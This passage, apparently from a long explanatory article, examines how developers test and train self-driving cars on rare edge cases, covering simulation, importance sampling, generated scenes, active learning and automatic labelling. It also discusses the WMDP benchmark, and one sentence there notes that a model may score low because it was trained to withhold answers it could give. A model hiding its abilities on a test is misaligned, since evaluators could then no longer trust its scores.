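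On a test track, a dummy can take the impact instead of a person. Staging's greatest strength, however, is that researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same. In Kidd and Spivey's night-time tests, reflective strips made two cars stop slowing for a mannequin, and the researchers could attribute the difference to the strips because they had changed nothing else. Pedestrians in fleet recordings would have differed in clothing, speed, lighting and much else.

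Staged tests cover a narrow range of situations. Hundreds of successful runs with the same dummy would show little about how the car responds to a child, a person in a wheelchair or a pedestrian who hesitates. Some developers put virtual traffic around a real car so they can vary the tests more easily.

### Images that testers may not hold

Some examples can't be staged safely because the examples themselves are harmful. A developer of an image generator needs to know whether it can produce sexual images of children. In Britain, making or possessing such an image is a crime even if a computer generated it, so a tester who got the generator to produce one would risk breaking the law.

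In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations test models for this ability. The amendment would remove the legal risk for those testers but leave most of the practical problems. A test that found the ability would still produce an illegal image, which somebody would have to judge and then destroy or guard. The testers also couldn't publish their test set, so others couldn't repeat the work and the public would have to trust their summary.

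Testers can do some of the work without viewing the harmful material. Stanford researchers examined LAION-5B by comparing digital fingerprints of its images with fingerprints of known abuse images, and outside organisations that may lawfully handle such material confirmed 1,008 cases. The method protects both the researchers and the victims, although it can only detect images that somebody has already found and registered. Testers can use it to remove known material from a training set, but not to establish what a model trained on the remaining images would generate.

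### Questions in place of dangerous knowledge

Technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon raises a similar difficulty. A test with accurate questions and answers would itself be useful to an attacker, so researchers write safer substitutes. The best-known is the 2024 WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts designed the questions to test knowledge close to the dangerous kind and removed those they considered too sensitive to publish. The work was expensive for labelled text, at more than $200,000, or about $55 per question.

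The stand-in rests on the assumption that a model that can answer questions about the neighbouring material can probably answer questions about the hazardous material too. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails on the prerequisites is unlikely to be much help with the rest, unless its developer has merely trained it to withhold answers it could give. A high score may mean only that the model was trained on a lot of textbooks.

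The score doesn't measure whether a model can plan a long task or notice when a step has gone wrong, because the model only has to choose among four answers. The questions are mild enough to answer, so they don't show whether the model would refuse a dangerous request. They also don't test whether the person asking could use a correct answer or needed it. Measuring those things takes controlled studies with people and private tests under restricted access, whose results are as hard for outsiders to check as a car company's crash recordings.

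### Harm to the people who label

Most of the evidence on annotators comes from content moderators, who do closely related work for social media companies. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist assessed 144 former Facebook moderators who were suing the company and its contractor, and The Guardian reported in December 2024 that 81 percent of them had severe post-traumatic stress disorder.

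That figure can't be used as a rate for the occupation, because the 144 were all claimants who volunteered for the assessment, and there was no comparison group of similar workers in other jobs. Still, many people became seriously ill, and so many severe cases are hard to attribute to chance. Labelling for AI may be somewhat better or worse than moderation, depending on the material, the hours and the support.

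Crash footage is usually less extreme than what those moderators saw, but it isn't harmless. One of the people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed searches for clips of injured riders, and somebody has to watch them. Small changes to the work can reduce exposure. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested a tool that blurs an image until the reviewer chooses to reveal part of it, and found that people could still moderate accurately and quickly. But to assign a safety label, an annotator may have to reveal the part they would rather not see, for example to check whether the person on the ground is moving.

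## Simulated and generated edge cases: experiments and their limits

In a simulator, a developer can repeat a fatal collision thousands of times without hurting anyone. The program places every road user, so most of the labels require no manual work. GM's *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (2026) describes Boxworld, a simplified simulator that covers 1,000 kilometres of driving per second on a graphics processor. At that speed, one processor would cover the 275 million miles of Kalra and Paddock's calculation in about five days. But Boxworld reduces traffic to positions, speeds and rules of the road, and GM uses it for training. Simulated miles are evidence about real streets only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic and the car fails in the simulator when it would fail on a real street.

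### Making a rare crash common

Random driving in a simulator is as uneventful as real driving, so developers who want to measure a crash rate usually use importance sampling. They simulate rare events more often than they naturally occur, then multiply each result by an importance weight, which is the event's natural probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits her on a tenth of those trips. The crash rate is then one in 100,000 trips, and measuring it by plain sampling with a standard error of 10 percent takes about ten million trips. The developer instead makes the pedestrian step out on half of all trips, which gives two weights:

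- **Trip with the pedestrian:** 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002
- **Trip without her:** 0.9999 / 0.5 ≈ 2

In 2,000 trips, she steps out about 1,000 times and the car hits her about 100 times. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct. The standard error is again about 10 percent, but the test is 5,000 times shorter.

To see why this works in general, let P(x) be the natural probability of a trip x, let q(x) be its probability in the test, and let C(x) equal 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of the weighted result is

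Σ q(x) × C(x) × P(x)/q(x) = Σ C(x) × P(x)

The test probability q cancels, leaving the natural crash rate. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every trip x that could naturally end in a crash. If the test never includes a cyclist running a red light, the estimate omits those crashes and no weight can restore them. The developer also has to know P, the natural probability of each trip. If the developer assumes that pedestrians step out on one trip in 10,000 but they actually do so on one in 1,000, the estimate will be a tenth of the true rate, however many trips the simulator runs.

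An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in a single test. Suppose the car also has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing on a trip without the pedestrian. About one in every thousand tests of 2,000 trips will include such a crash, and the rest will give an estimate that is slightly too low. When a test does include one, the crash has a weight of 2 and adds 2/2,000 to the estimate, making it roughly ninety times too high.

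Complex scenes produce far more extreme weights, because the weight of a trip is the product of the weights of every choice made during it. If each choice is between two equally likely moves and the test picks one of them 60 percent of the time, the weight of each choice is 0.83 or 1.25. After 100 such choices, the average squared weight is about 59, so the test gives roughly as much information as one with a 59th of the trips. Eight vehicles that each make ten choices a second for ten seconds make 800 choices, which reduces the effective number of trips by a factor of about 150 trillion.

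### Virtual traffic around a real car

Feng, Sun and colleagues avoid most of this loss in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by leaving the traffic alone nearly all the time. In their highway simulator, each vehicle around the one being tested chooses one of 33 moves ten times a second: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. The vehicles normally choose with probabilities based on recordings of human drivers. As long as a measure of criticality shows no risk of a crash within about a second, nothing interferes with those choices and each has a weight of 1.

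At a critical moment, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. If a human driver would cut in with a probability of 0.001 and the network raises that to 0.1, a cut-in has a weight of 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, and holding back has a weight of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. Most trips have only a few weights that differ from 1.

The network also has to learn from rare events, which is the problem in Liu and Feng's theorem. Feng and colleagues therefore delete the uncritical steps from its training data and join the critical ones together, so that training links a crash directly to the decision that led to it seconds earlier. To test this, they trained two networks to make a car crash by controlling the eight nearest vehicles. The network trained on all the data got stuck at the start. The other, trained with 99.3 percent of the steps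 removed, learned to cause crashes, including one in which three vehicles boxed the car in.

The group then moved to test tracks. A Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on the track while a traffic simulator followed its position and moved virtual vehicles around it. The car braked and steered as though the virtual vehicles were real. The figures below are the number of trips needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent.

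| Setting | Plain sampling | Feng and colleagues' method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

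Feng and colleagues checked their simulated results for the 400-metre highway by running 234 million ordinary trips as well as 3.15 million with hostile traffic. The weighted crash rate from the hostile-traffic trips agreed with the ordinary rate within the precision of the test. That precision is moderate because, at 1.58 crashes per ten million trips, the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes.

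The track results have no such check, because nobody drove a real car on 25 million ordinary trips. Their margin of error comes from the weights of 156 or 117 trips, and a test can look precise because a rare trip with an enormous weight hasn't occurred yet. The speed-up of more than 100,000-fold is therefore less certain than the speed-up of about 2,000-fold.

The virtual vehicles also reflect no light, so the track tests mainly covered the car's decisions and physical response. A camera that overlooks real vehicles could go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They suggest adding conditions such as weather later, which would require large amounts of natural driving data. Until someone adds pedestrians and parked vans in the same way, the method can't give a crash rate for the van scene.

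### Finding failures and measuring their rate

Many developers use simulators to find failures without trying to measure how often they occur. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested a simple collision-avoidance system at a simulated pedestrian crossing. A learning program controlled the pedestrian's speed and earned a reward whenever the car came closer than a calculated safe distance. Over 10,000 trips, it learned which speeds put the pedestrian in front of the car. In one typical failure, the pedestrian walked at about 2 metres per second and was still in the road when the car arrived, but would have finished crossing by then at 4 metres per second.

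That finding is useful to an engineer, who can now examine why the system reacts too late. But Karunakaran and colleagues also divide the 7,277 successful trips by 10,000 and report a 72 percent probability that the system meets its specification. This figure depends on the search as well as the car. Early trips used random speeds, later ones used speeds chosen to cause failure, and no importance weights correct for the difference. In a longer run, the later trips would have made up a larger share, and the percentage would probably have changed even with the same car and crossing. The pedestrian's speeds also went up to 10 metres per second, a sprinter's pace.

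In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the car crashed on 3.21 of every thousand trips in hostile traffic, about 20,000 times the natural rate. Someone who read that raw figure as the car's natural crash rate would overstate it by that factor and condemn a fairly safe car. A less effective search might find no crashes, which could lead someone to conclude that a dangerous car was safe.

Even with weights, a search that causes more crashes isn't necessarily a better test. In one variant of Feng and colleagues' method, the network was trained on data from the same traffic it was learning to control. Crashes rose sharply during training, but the resulting test underestimated the natural crash rate, probably because the network mostly produced crashes that were easy to cause and too few of other kinds. To prevent this, the researchers kept the traffic used for collecting data fixed throughout training.

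### Training on near misses

The same Michigan group has since applied its methods to training the car. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, a news item on a study published in Nature Communications in 2026, describes the group's attempt to solve a "seesaw problem". When engineers find a failure and train the car on variations of it, another failure appears somewhere else. To address this, the group trained the car on near misses as well as crashes, as Liu and Feng had recommended.

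University of Michigan Engineering reports a 90 percent improvement in the vehicle's safety performance in tests at Mcity, the university's test track, but doesn't give the baseline. *Self-driving cars*, by the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, one of the study's funders, repeats the figure, also without a baseline. The baseline affects what the figure means. Suppose the original software crashes on 100 of every million trips, training on crashes alone reduces that to 20, and adding near misses reduces it to 10. The improvement is 90 percent over the original software but 50 percent over training on crashes, and only the second comparison measures what near misses contribute.

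In July 2024, the group's laboratory posted code titled *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"*. The title closely matches the seesaw problem, so the code probably belongs to this project and could help outsiders reconstruct the comparison. For now, the 90 percent figure shows that the training helped on the group's own tests, but not how much of the benefit came from near misses.

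Henry Liu, who led the work, says that near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. That ratio depends on how close an encounter has to be to count. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded American drivers in the 2000s, identified 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. It counted an encounter as a near-crash only if it required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, whereas a definition based on distance or time to collision can include many encounters that nobody on the road would have noticed. A developer should therefore not expect real recordings to contain a thousand useful near misses for every crash.

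### Crashes rebuilt from text and video

Simulated drivers based on ordinary traffic may rarely make the mistakes that cause real crashes. Crash reports describe those mistakes, but usually without distances or speeds. Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, avoid the need for these measurements by using the reports as precedents. A language model rewrites each of about 1,400 American crash narratives from the driver's point of view, so that "V1" becomes "ego vehicle", and divides it into parts such as the road, the obstacles and the driver's action. When a second model, GPT-4o, judges a proposed action in a new scene, the system retrieves similar cases and adds them to the prompt.

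People had labelled 1,275 combinations of scene and action as unsafe, safe but not what a reasonable driver would choose, or reasonable, with equal numbers in each class. The results show the share of each class that GPT-4o classified correctly.

| Cases supplied to the model | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 percent | 72 percent |
| Ordinary driving only | 27 percent | 68 percent |
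| Ordinary driving and crashes | 53 percent | 50 percent |

Patrikar and colleagues emphasise the first column, where crash reports made the model much less overcautious, but the second column matters more for safety. With crash reports, the model failed to recognise half of the unsafe actions, compared with 28 percent when it had no precedents. They attribute this to the small size of the collection and the model's tendency to treat the absence of a similar crash as weak evidence of safety. A more elaborate version, which also considers alternative actions, reduced the share of unsafe actions that the model called reasonable from 36 to 24 percent. Neither version is ready to supervise a car, though the retrieval step could help reviewers find recordings that resemble known crashes.

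Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, also generated scenes from American crash reports, but got more usable scenes from short descriptions they designed themselves. Their generator, CollisionGen, turns a description of a collision into vehicle movements on a real road map. Of 53,510 generated scenes, 2,268 passed a filter that required the car to keep to its lane and a collision to occur. The researchers then discarded scenes in which every manoeuvre on a fixed list led to a crash, which left 1,902, compared with 517 from crash reports.

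These scenes contain no example of a driver escaping, so a planner can't learn from them by imitation. Instead, a simulator scores every manoeuvre on the list for safety, progress and comfort, and the scores serve as labels. This labelling takes little effort and works because the simulator has the exact position of every vehicle. The training method, SafeFusion, mixes these scenes with ordinary driving.

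On 200 test scenes, SafeFusion raised the planner's overall score from 0.266 to 0.415, the 56 percent improvement reported in the paper's abstract. Almost half of that gain came from dropping imitation learning, which alone raised the score to 0.336. Adding the collision scenes improved on that by 24 percent. The test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, so the planner could have learned patterns specific to the generator as well as how to avoid a crash.

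Wang and colleagues ran two tests on recorded traffic. In ordinary driving, the score barely changed (0.832 compared with 0.831), which is reassuring because a planner that treats every scene as a likely crash could be too cautious to use. When they increased the share of collision scenes from about one batch in ten to about one in five, this score fell to 0.802. In the second test, on recorded scenes where the original planner had failed or come too close to a collision, the score rose from 0.264 to 0.400. This comparison favours the new planner, because the researchers chose scenes on which the original did badly, and almost any different planner would have done better.

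Surveillance video preserves more of a real crash than a written report does. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 1,000 videos of road accidents. Software detected the vehicles, tracked them and estimated their distance from the camera. The researchers then excluded poor recordings, crashes that no one could have avoided and videos that began too late, which left 144 scenes. They hand-labelled the 385 people and vehicles involved, recording whether each had caused the danger and whether its reaction had made matters better or worse.

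Stoler and colleagues used this small collection to make simulated attackers more realistic, because they tend to drive at the car in ways no real driver would. Their program generates several possible movements for the attacker and picks the one that most resembles dangerous behaviour in the recordings. Driving models trained against these attackers succeeded 9.2 percent more often on average across seven settings. The positions in the collection are estimated from a single camera, so they are better suited to simulating dangerous driving in general than to reconstructing a particular accident to the centimetre.

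### Generated camera views

The methods described so far mostly generate movements. A perception model also needs images, and a driving model typically needs them from several cameras at once. Ordinary dashboard cameras record many rare events, but only from the front. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates the other views from the front video. It estimates the car's path from that video and projects the footage into the other views. A video-generation model then fills in the missing parts, using the views it has already generated to keep neighbouring cameras consistent.

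This approach combines a real hazard ahead with partly invented surroundings. Judging by the paper's error scores, the generated side and rear views of unfamiliar scenes typically differed from the true ones by 22 to 26 percent of the full brightness range per pixel. Such errors are unavoidable in areas the front camera never captured. If a cyclist was beside the car but never in front of it, the generated side view will probably omit her, and a label marking that side as clear would be wrong.

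To test whether the generated views are good enough for training, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, an Nvidia driving model, using four input views, two of which came from the generator. They then ran each version through 53 rare events in a simulator, twice per event, and scored its driving, with higher scores being better. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the model's own actions determine what it encounters next.

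| Added training data | Average | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.457 | 0.534 | 0.575 | 0.683 |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.733 | 0.936 |
| Random clips and rare events, real views | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.758 | 0.938 |
| Random clips and rare events, generated views | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.662 | 0.717 | 0.935 |
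| The same plus Waymo events, real views | 0.736 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.735 | 0.958 |
| The same plus Waymo events, generated views | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.765 | 0.950 |

The paper highlights the rise in score from 0.534 to 0.748, but 10,000 randomly chosen clips account for 85 percent of it. Adding rare events with real views raised the score by a further 0.048, while the same kind of data with generated views raised it by 0.032, about two-thirds as much. That is a good result for footage that would otherwise be unusable. However, the whole gain from generated views came from complex intersections. For cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, the model did slightly worse with generated views than with random clips alone.

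The collision rate fell from 11.1 percent with random clips to zero with either kind of rare data. These percentages fit a total of about 18 cases, so 11.1 percent would be two collisions. A drop from two to none could easily be luck, and with no collisions in 18 cases, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 15 percent.

When the views were generated, adding rare events from Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset improved scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones but lowered them for complex intersections, leaving the average unchanged. With real views, the average fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop at intersections to the Waymo data having too few scenes in which people direct traffic or cones mark the way. The drop also occurred with real views, so the generator can't be the main cause. Adding rare data without checking which kinds of events it contains may therefore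 make a model worse at something it already did well.

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates whole driving scenes. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments. A world model predicts how a scene will change in response to an action, so the simulated view changes as the car brakes or turns. Waymo's version produces matching camera images and laser scans, and engineers can change the weather, the layout or the car's route. The company uses it to expose its driving software to situations that its fleet has almost never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The announcement included examples of such scenes but no measurements of whether the software's failures in them also occur on real roads.

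### Whether a generator repeats the gaps in its data

Hodge and colleagues list sampling bias as one reason a model's training data differ from the data it receives in use. A generator trained on the same data can reproduce the bias. If few of its training images show pedestrians wearing reflective strips, the generator may rarely produce such images, or may draw the strips in a way that doesn't cause detection errors. The developer would then have a larger dataset that still has too few useful examples of this case.

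A generator can recombine familiar parts into events that nobody recorded. For example, Feng and colleagues' simulated drivers boxed in a car using moves that are each ordinary. Recombination helps with corner cases in the strict sense, such as the van scene, whose parts all appear in normal driving, but it helps less when the generator lacks one of the parts.

Another reply is to use data from outside the fleet. Stoler and colleagues took accidents from surveillance camera footage, and Waymo built on a model trained on broader data than its own driving logs. Such a model can probably generate an elephant. It is harder to establish whether the elephant's movements and laser reflections are correct, because Waymo has few real examples to compare them with. This objection applies most strongly to the rarest events, for which generated data would be most valuable but developers have the least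 real data to check it against.

For more common events, researchers can compare a simulator with accident records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres in simulated human traffic at a roundabout, compared with 1.21 at the real one. The mix of crash types and severities also resembled that in police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is good evidence that a simulator can reproduce natural frequencies, which importance sampling depends on. However, the comparison covers a single roundabout, and it would be weaker evidence if the researchers had adjusted the simulator to fit the same records. It also concerns human drivers, so it can't show whether an automated car's simulated failures would be realistic.

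Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulated and real tests of a self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They used a simulator to find situations in which a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, behaved safely or unsafely near a pedestrian, then repeated a selection with a real car and a dummy on a test track. Of the cases they repeated, 62.5 percent of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3 percent of the safe ones were also safe there. The simulator therefore helped the team find real failures with few track runs, but it didn't always predict how the real car would behave. Because there were so few runs, neither percentage is precise, and both apply to one simulator and one version of the software.

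A developer could make a similar comparison with generated images by recreating Kidd and Spivey's crosswalk in a world model, with the same lighting and reflective strips, and running a detector known to miss the mannequin on the track. If the detector easily finds the generated mannequin, the images lack whatever caused the real failure, and generating more of them would not help to find that cause.

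## Experiments on cheaper labels for training data

A simulated scene comes with the exact position of every road user. A recording of a real street doesn't, so a developer has to pay people to find and label the useful recordings, or use a cheaper substitute. The cost has two parts:

total cost = examples screened × screening cost + examples labelled × (cost per label × number of labellers + adjudication)

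Adjudication is the cost, averaged over all labelled examples, of having another person settle disagreements.

### Which part of the bill is largest

Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues estimate in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) that drawing a box around one object takes 7 seconds and costs $0.036 through Amazon's SageMaker service. Tracing the outline of everything in an image can take 1.5 hours. At the same hourly rate of about $18.50, labelling that image would cost $28. As a rough guide to the cost of expert judgement, the 2024 WMDP benchmark cost about $55 per question, including writing the question.

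Suppose one image in 3,000 is worth having, which is close to the rate in Waymo's search of its logs, and that checking an image costs the same as drawing one box, $0.036. Suppose also that two people label each wanted image and a third settles one case in five at the same price. If people do all the screening, finding each wanted image costs 3,000 × $0.036, or $108. An image in BDD, a driving dataset from Berkeley, has about 18 labelled objects, so one person's boxes for it cost $0.66.

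| Kind of label | Labelling cost per wanted image | Labelling as a share of the total, if people screen everything | The same share, if a model screens first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | $1.46 | 1 percent | 92 percent |
| Full outlines | $61 | 36 percent | over 99 percent |
| Expert judgement | $121 | 53 percent | over 99 percent |

The last column uses Griffin and colleagues' figure for a vision-language model that labelled BDD's 70,000 training images on a rented processor for $0.29. At that rate, 3,000 images cost about a cent. If people then review the model's selections and confirm 30 percent of them, as Waymo's reviewers did, the review adds $0.12 per wanted image. Mining therefore removes nearly all of the screening cost, and labelling becomes the larger expense. The calculation leaves out the cost of recording the images and of any wanted images the model misses.

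### Letting a model choose what people label

Active learning aims to reduce the number of examples people label. People first label a small starting set, and the developer trains a model on it. A program then scores the unlabelled examples, people label those with the highest scores, and the developer retrains the model. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Uncertainty selection often scores examples by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to each possible answer. If a detector gives a 50 percent chance that a pedestrian is present, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. Diversity selection does not use these probabilities and instead picks examples unlike those already chosen. The core-set method repeatedly picks the example farthest from its nearest labelled or chosen neighbour, measuring distance in the model's internal representation.

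Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared both methods with random selection. They trained a driving model on 1,000 ten-second clips, then added clips from a pool of 31,539 and scored the model's driving out of 100. The model scored 72.0 before the additions.

| How the program chose clips | Score after adding 1,000 clips | Clips needed to match 1,000 random ones |
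|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.8 | 1,000 |
| Uncertainty | 71.1 | 8,000 |
| Diversity (core-set) | 80.5 | 220 |
| MOSAIC, the researchers' own method | 81.7 | 180 |

The clips chosen for uncertainty didn't improve the model, possibly because a planner can be uncertain when several paths are equally good, and it learns little from such clips. The figure of 8,000 is the largest number of clips in the experiment, so the true requirement may be higher. The differences were smaller on a second dataset, whose makers had already selected for difficult driving. Selecting for diversity required 53 to 79 percent as many clips as random choice, and selecting for uncertainty required 136 to 200 percent.

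MOSAIC groups clips by city, estimates from small pilot runs how quickly each city's clips stop helping, and takes the next clip from the city with the largest expected gain. Within a city, it ranks clips by the model's driving score on them. Calculating that score requires a map and the positions of other road users, so clips in the pool must already have labels of some kind. The trial therefore shows a saving in training data more than in annotators' hours. Its results are also overall driving scores, which could rise while the model gets worse at handling rare situations.

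Selecting images by the model's uncertainty did better in other trials. In *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025), entropy selection picked 35 percent of its images from the rarer class, compared with 13 percent for random selection, and the error rate fell from 11 to 6 percent. But the rarer class was normal lungs, so the result doesn't show that the method finds dangerous cases. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) reports that on two image datasets, neither entropy nor core-set selection was ever significantly worse than random selection. Both helped most when the wanted class was scarcest in the pool.

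Studies of driving data often report large savings in labels. In *HeAL3D*, Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp (2025) used 24 percent of the examples in KITTI, a German street dataset, to match a detector trained on all of them. Their method selects examples by combining uncertainty with an object's distance and the number of laser points on it. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025), which selects for diversity, needed 60 percent of KITTI's labels for a different task, detection from a single camera. Such figures depend on the baseline. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), results for random selection vary by as much as 13 percent between studies with the same data and settings, so a comparison with a single random run is weak evidence.

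### Errors the model is sure of

If a detector gives a pedestrian in reflective strips only a 2 percent chance of being a person, the entropy of that prediction is just 0.14 bits, so uncertainty selection will choose hundreds of blurry but harmless images instead. The detector may also draw no box around the pedestrian, in which case there is no probability to score.

Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured this problem in text, using social media comments of which 1.34 percent were hate speech against a religious group. The starting set had 50 such comments, all aimed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. Each method then chose 1,000 more, and the researchers tested whether the finished classifier recognised hate speech against the seven groups missing from the starting set. The results are averages of 25 runs.

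| How the program chose comments | Recognised, missing groups | Recognised, Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 17 percent | 49 percent |
| Uncertainty (least confidence) | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Diversity (core-set) | 16 percent | 30 percent |
| Discriminative active learning | 55 percent | 53 percent |

Discriminative active learning trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the comments that model rates most likely to be unlabelled. This method found 101 hateful comments, of which 94 (93 percent) were about the missing groups. Uncertainty selection found 69, of which 39 percent were about those groups.

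Silcock and Löwe conclude that the classifier was confidently wrong about the missing groups, so uncertainty selection rarely picked comments about them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier also became worse at recognising hate speech against Muslims. Even when the starting set covered every group, uncertainty selection produced a classifier that recognised only 5 percent of the hateful comments. For every classifier, at least four in five flagged comments were false alarms.

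On an easier task, in which the starting set omitted sports news, all eight active methods produced classifiers that recognised 86 to 91 percent of sports articles, compared with 56 percent for random choice. A few labelled sports articles were apparently enough. A developer can't easily tell which situation applies, because measuring it requires labelled examples of the missing group. Spending part of any labelling budget on diverse or random examples is therefore prudent. Even diverse selection doesn't guarantee coverage of rare cases, and *IDEAL-M3D* warns that its method may undersample extremely rare classes.

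### Adding severity to the score

None of these scores includes the harm a mistake would cause. Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*, propose to add it. Their example is a traffic-light classifier, and the method works as follows:

1. An annotator labels the light, rates how ambiguous the image is, and rates the consequences of a wrong answer as negligible, light, severe or fatal.
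2. If the consequences aren't negligible, the annotator marks visible factors that could cause an error, such as bad weather or a dirty lens.
3. Software calculates a criticality score, (Σ f_k × e_k) × s. Here f_k is 1 if factor k is present and 0 if not, e_k is a value that an expert has assigned to the factor, and s is the severity.
4. Small models learn to predict the ambiguity and criticality of images nobody has labelled.
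5. People next label the images with the highest average of uncertainty, diversity, ambiguity and criticality.

If severity is 3 and two factors worth 1 and 2 are present, the criticality is 3 × (1 + 2) = 9. But if the annotator sees no reason for an error, the sum is zero and so is the criticality, even when an error would be fatal. That would exclude the reflective strips, since most people would expect them to make a pedestrian easier to see. An expert could avoid this by giving every image a small minimum value instead of zero.

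Rajendran and colleagues propose an experiment comparing six ways of choosing images but had not run it. They have no evidence that annotators agree on severity, that a small model can predict it, or that the resulting classifier makes fewer dangerous mistakes. *ActiveAD* (2024) tested a stand-in for severity, a "soft collision" score that favours clips in which the car is close to other vehicles or obstacles. The method outperformed its competitors in rain, at night and during overtaking, but it combined that score with other criteria. Closeness is also a crude measure of severity, because it selects clips of dense traffic and of cars waiting at intersections.

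In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model's own risk estimate determines when an expert takes over during training. The paper warns that this estimate may be wrong in highly atypical situations. If the model fails to detect a danger, its estimate of how severe that danger is can't be relied on.

### Labels from machines that see more

Another approach replaces the annotator with the server software that detects and tracks road users for mining. The software uses the clearest views of each object to correct that object's boxes in other frames, so the pedestrian behind the van can get a box even where only her shoe shows. The developer then trains the car's smaller, faster model on the corrected boxes. The method fails if the detector doesn't find her in any frame, because there is no track to extend.

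*Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) fine-tuned four detectors on automatic labels for laser scans from a bicycle, with no manually labelled training data. Average precision, a score out of 100 that penalises missed objects and false alarms, rose by 18 to 32 points for pedestrians and cyclists and by much less for vehicles. Car-based datasets have relatively few pedestrians and cyclists, so automatic labels can help the rarer classes most. The trial compares detectors before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing later frames.

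A better viewpoint can also improve automatic labels. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) added information from an overhead drone to LISO, an automatic labeller for laser scans. Average precision in the bird's-eye view rose from 30 to 83 under a lenient overlap threshold.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model can label objects without training on the developer's data. The developer types in the class names, and the model draws boxes and gives each one a confidence score. Software keeps the boxes that score above a threshold, and the developer trains a small detector on them as though people had drawn them.

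Griffin and colleagues trained 445 detectors to test this method on four datasets. They estimate that people would take about 6,700 hours to label the training images and that an annotation service would charge $124,000, whereas one of their models labelled them in 1.3 hours for $1.18. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, a small detector trained on the model's labels reached an average precision of 54, compared with 59 for human labels. On BDD, a dataset of driving images, the best result with model labels was 30, compared with 43 for human labels. Scores on BDD varied widely between classes.

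| Class in BDD | Best score with automatic labels | Score with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 61 | 74 |
| Person | 43 | 51 |
| Bicycle | 25 | 33 |
| Rider | 4 | 31 |
| Motorcycle | 4 | 32 |

The score for cars fell by less than a fifth, while the scores for riders and motorcycles fell almost to zero. Some models labelled no riders at any threshold. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the class name is to blame, since "rider" is ambiguous, and suggest a more descriptive prompt. Newer models would probably also do better, but a developer would have to test them on riders to know.

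Automatic labels tend to be worst for things that were rare or went by another name in the labelling model's own training data, and those include many edge cases. Rarity in the developer's dataset alone doesn't make the labels poor. COCO has very few toasters, yet one detector trained on automatic labels scored 48 on them, compared with 30 for training on human labels. Toasters are common in photographs generally, so the labelling model's training data probably included many.

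A missing label also does more damage than a missing image. If an image contains an unlabelled motorcyclist, standard training treats the motorcyclist as background, and the detector learns to ignore motorcyclists. Raising the confidence threshold leaves more objects unlabelled. For one model on BDD, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the share of correct boxes from 80 to 94.5 percent but reduced the share of objects with a box from 25 to 1.5 percent. The strictest of three thresholds produced the worst detector in all eleven combinations of labeller and dataset that Griffin and colleagues examined in detail.

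### Labels from rules

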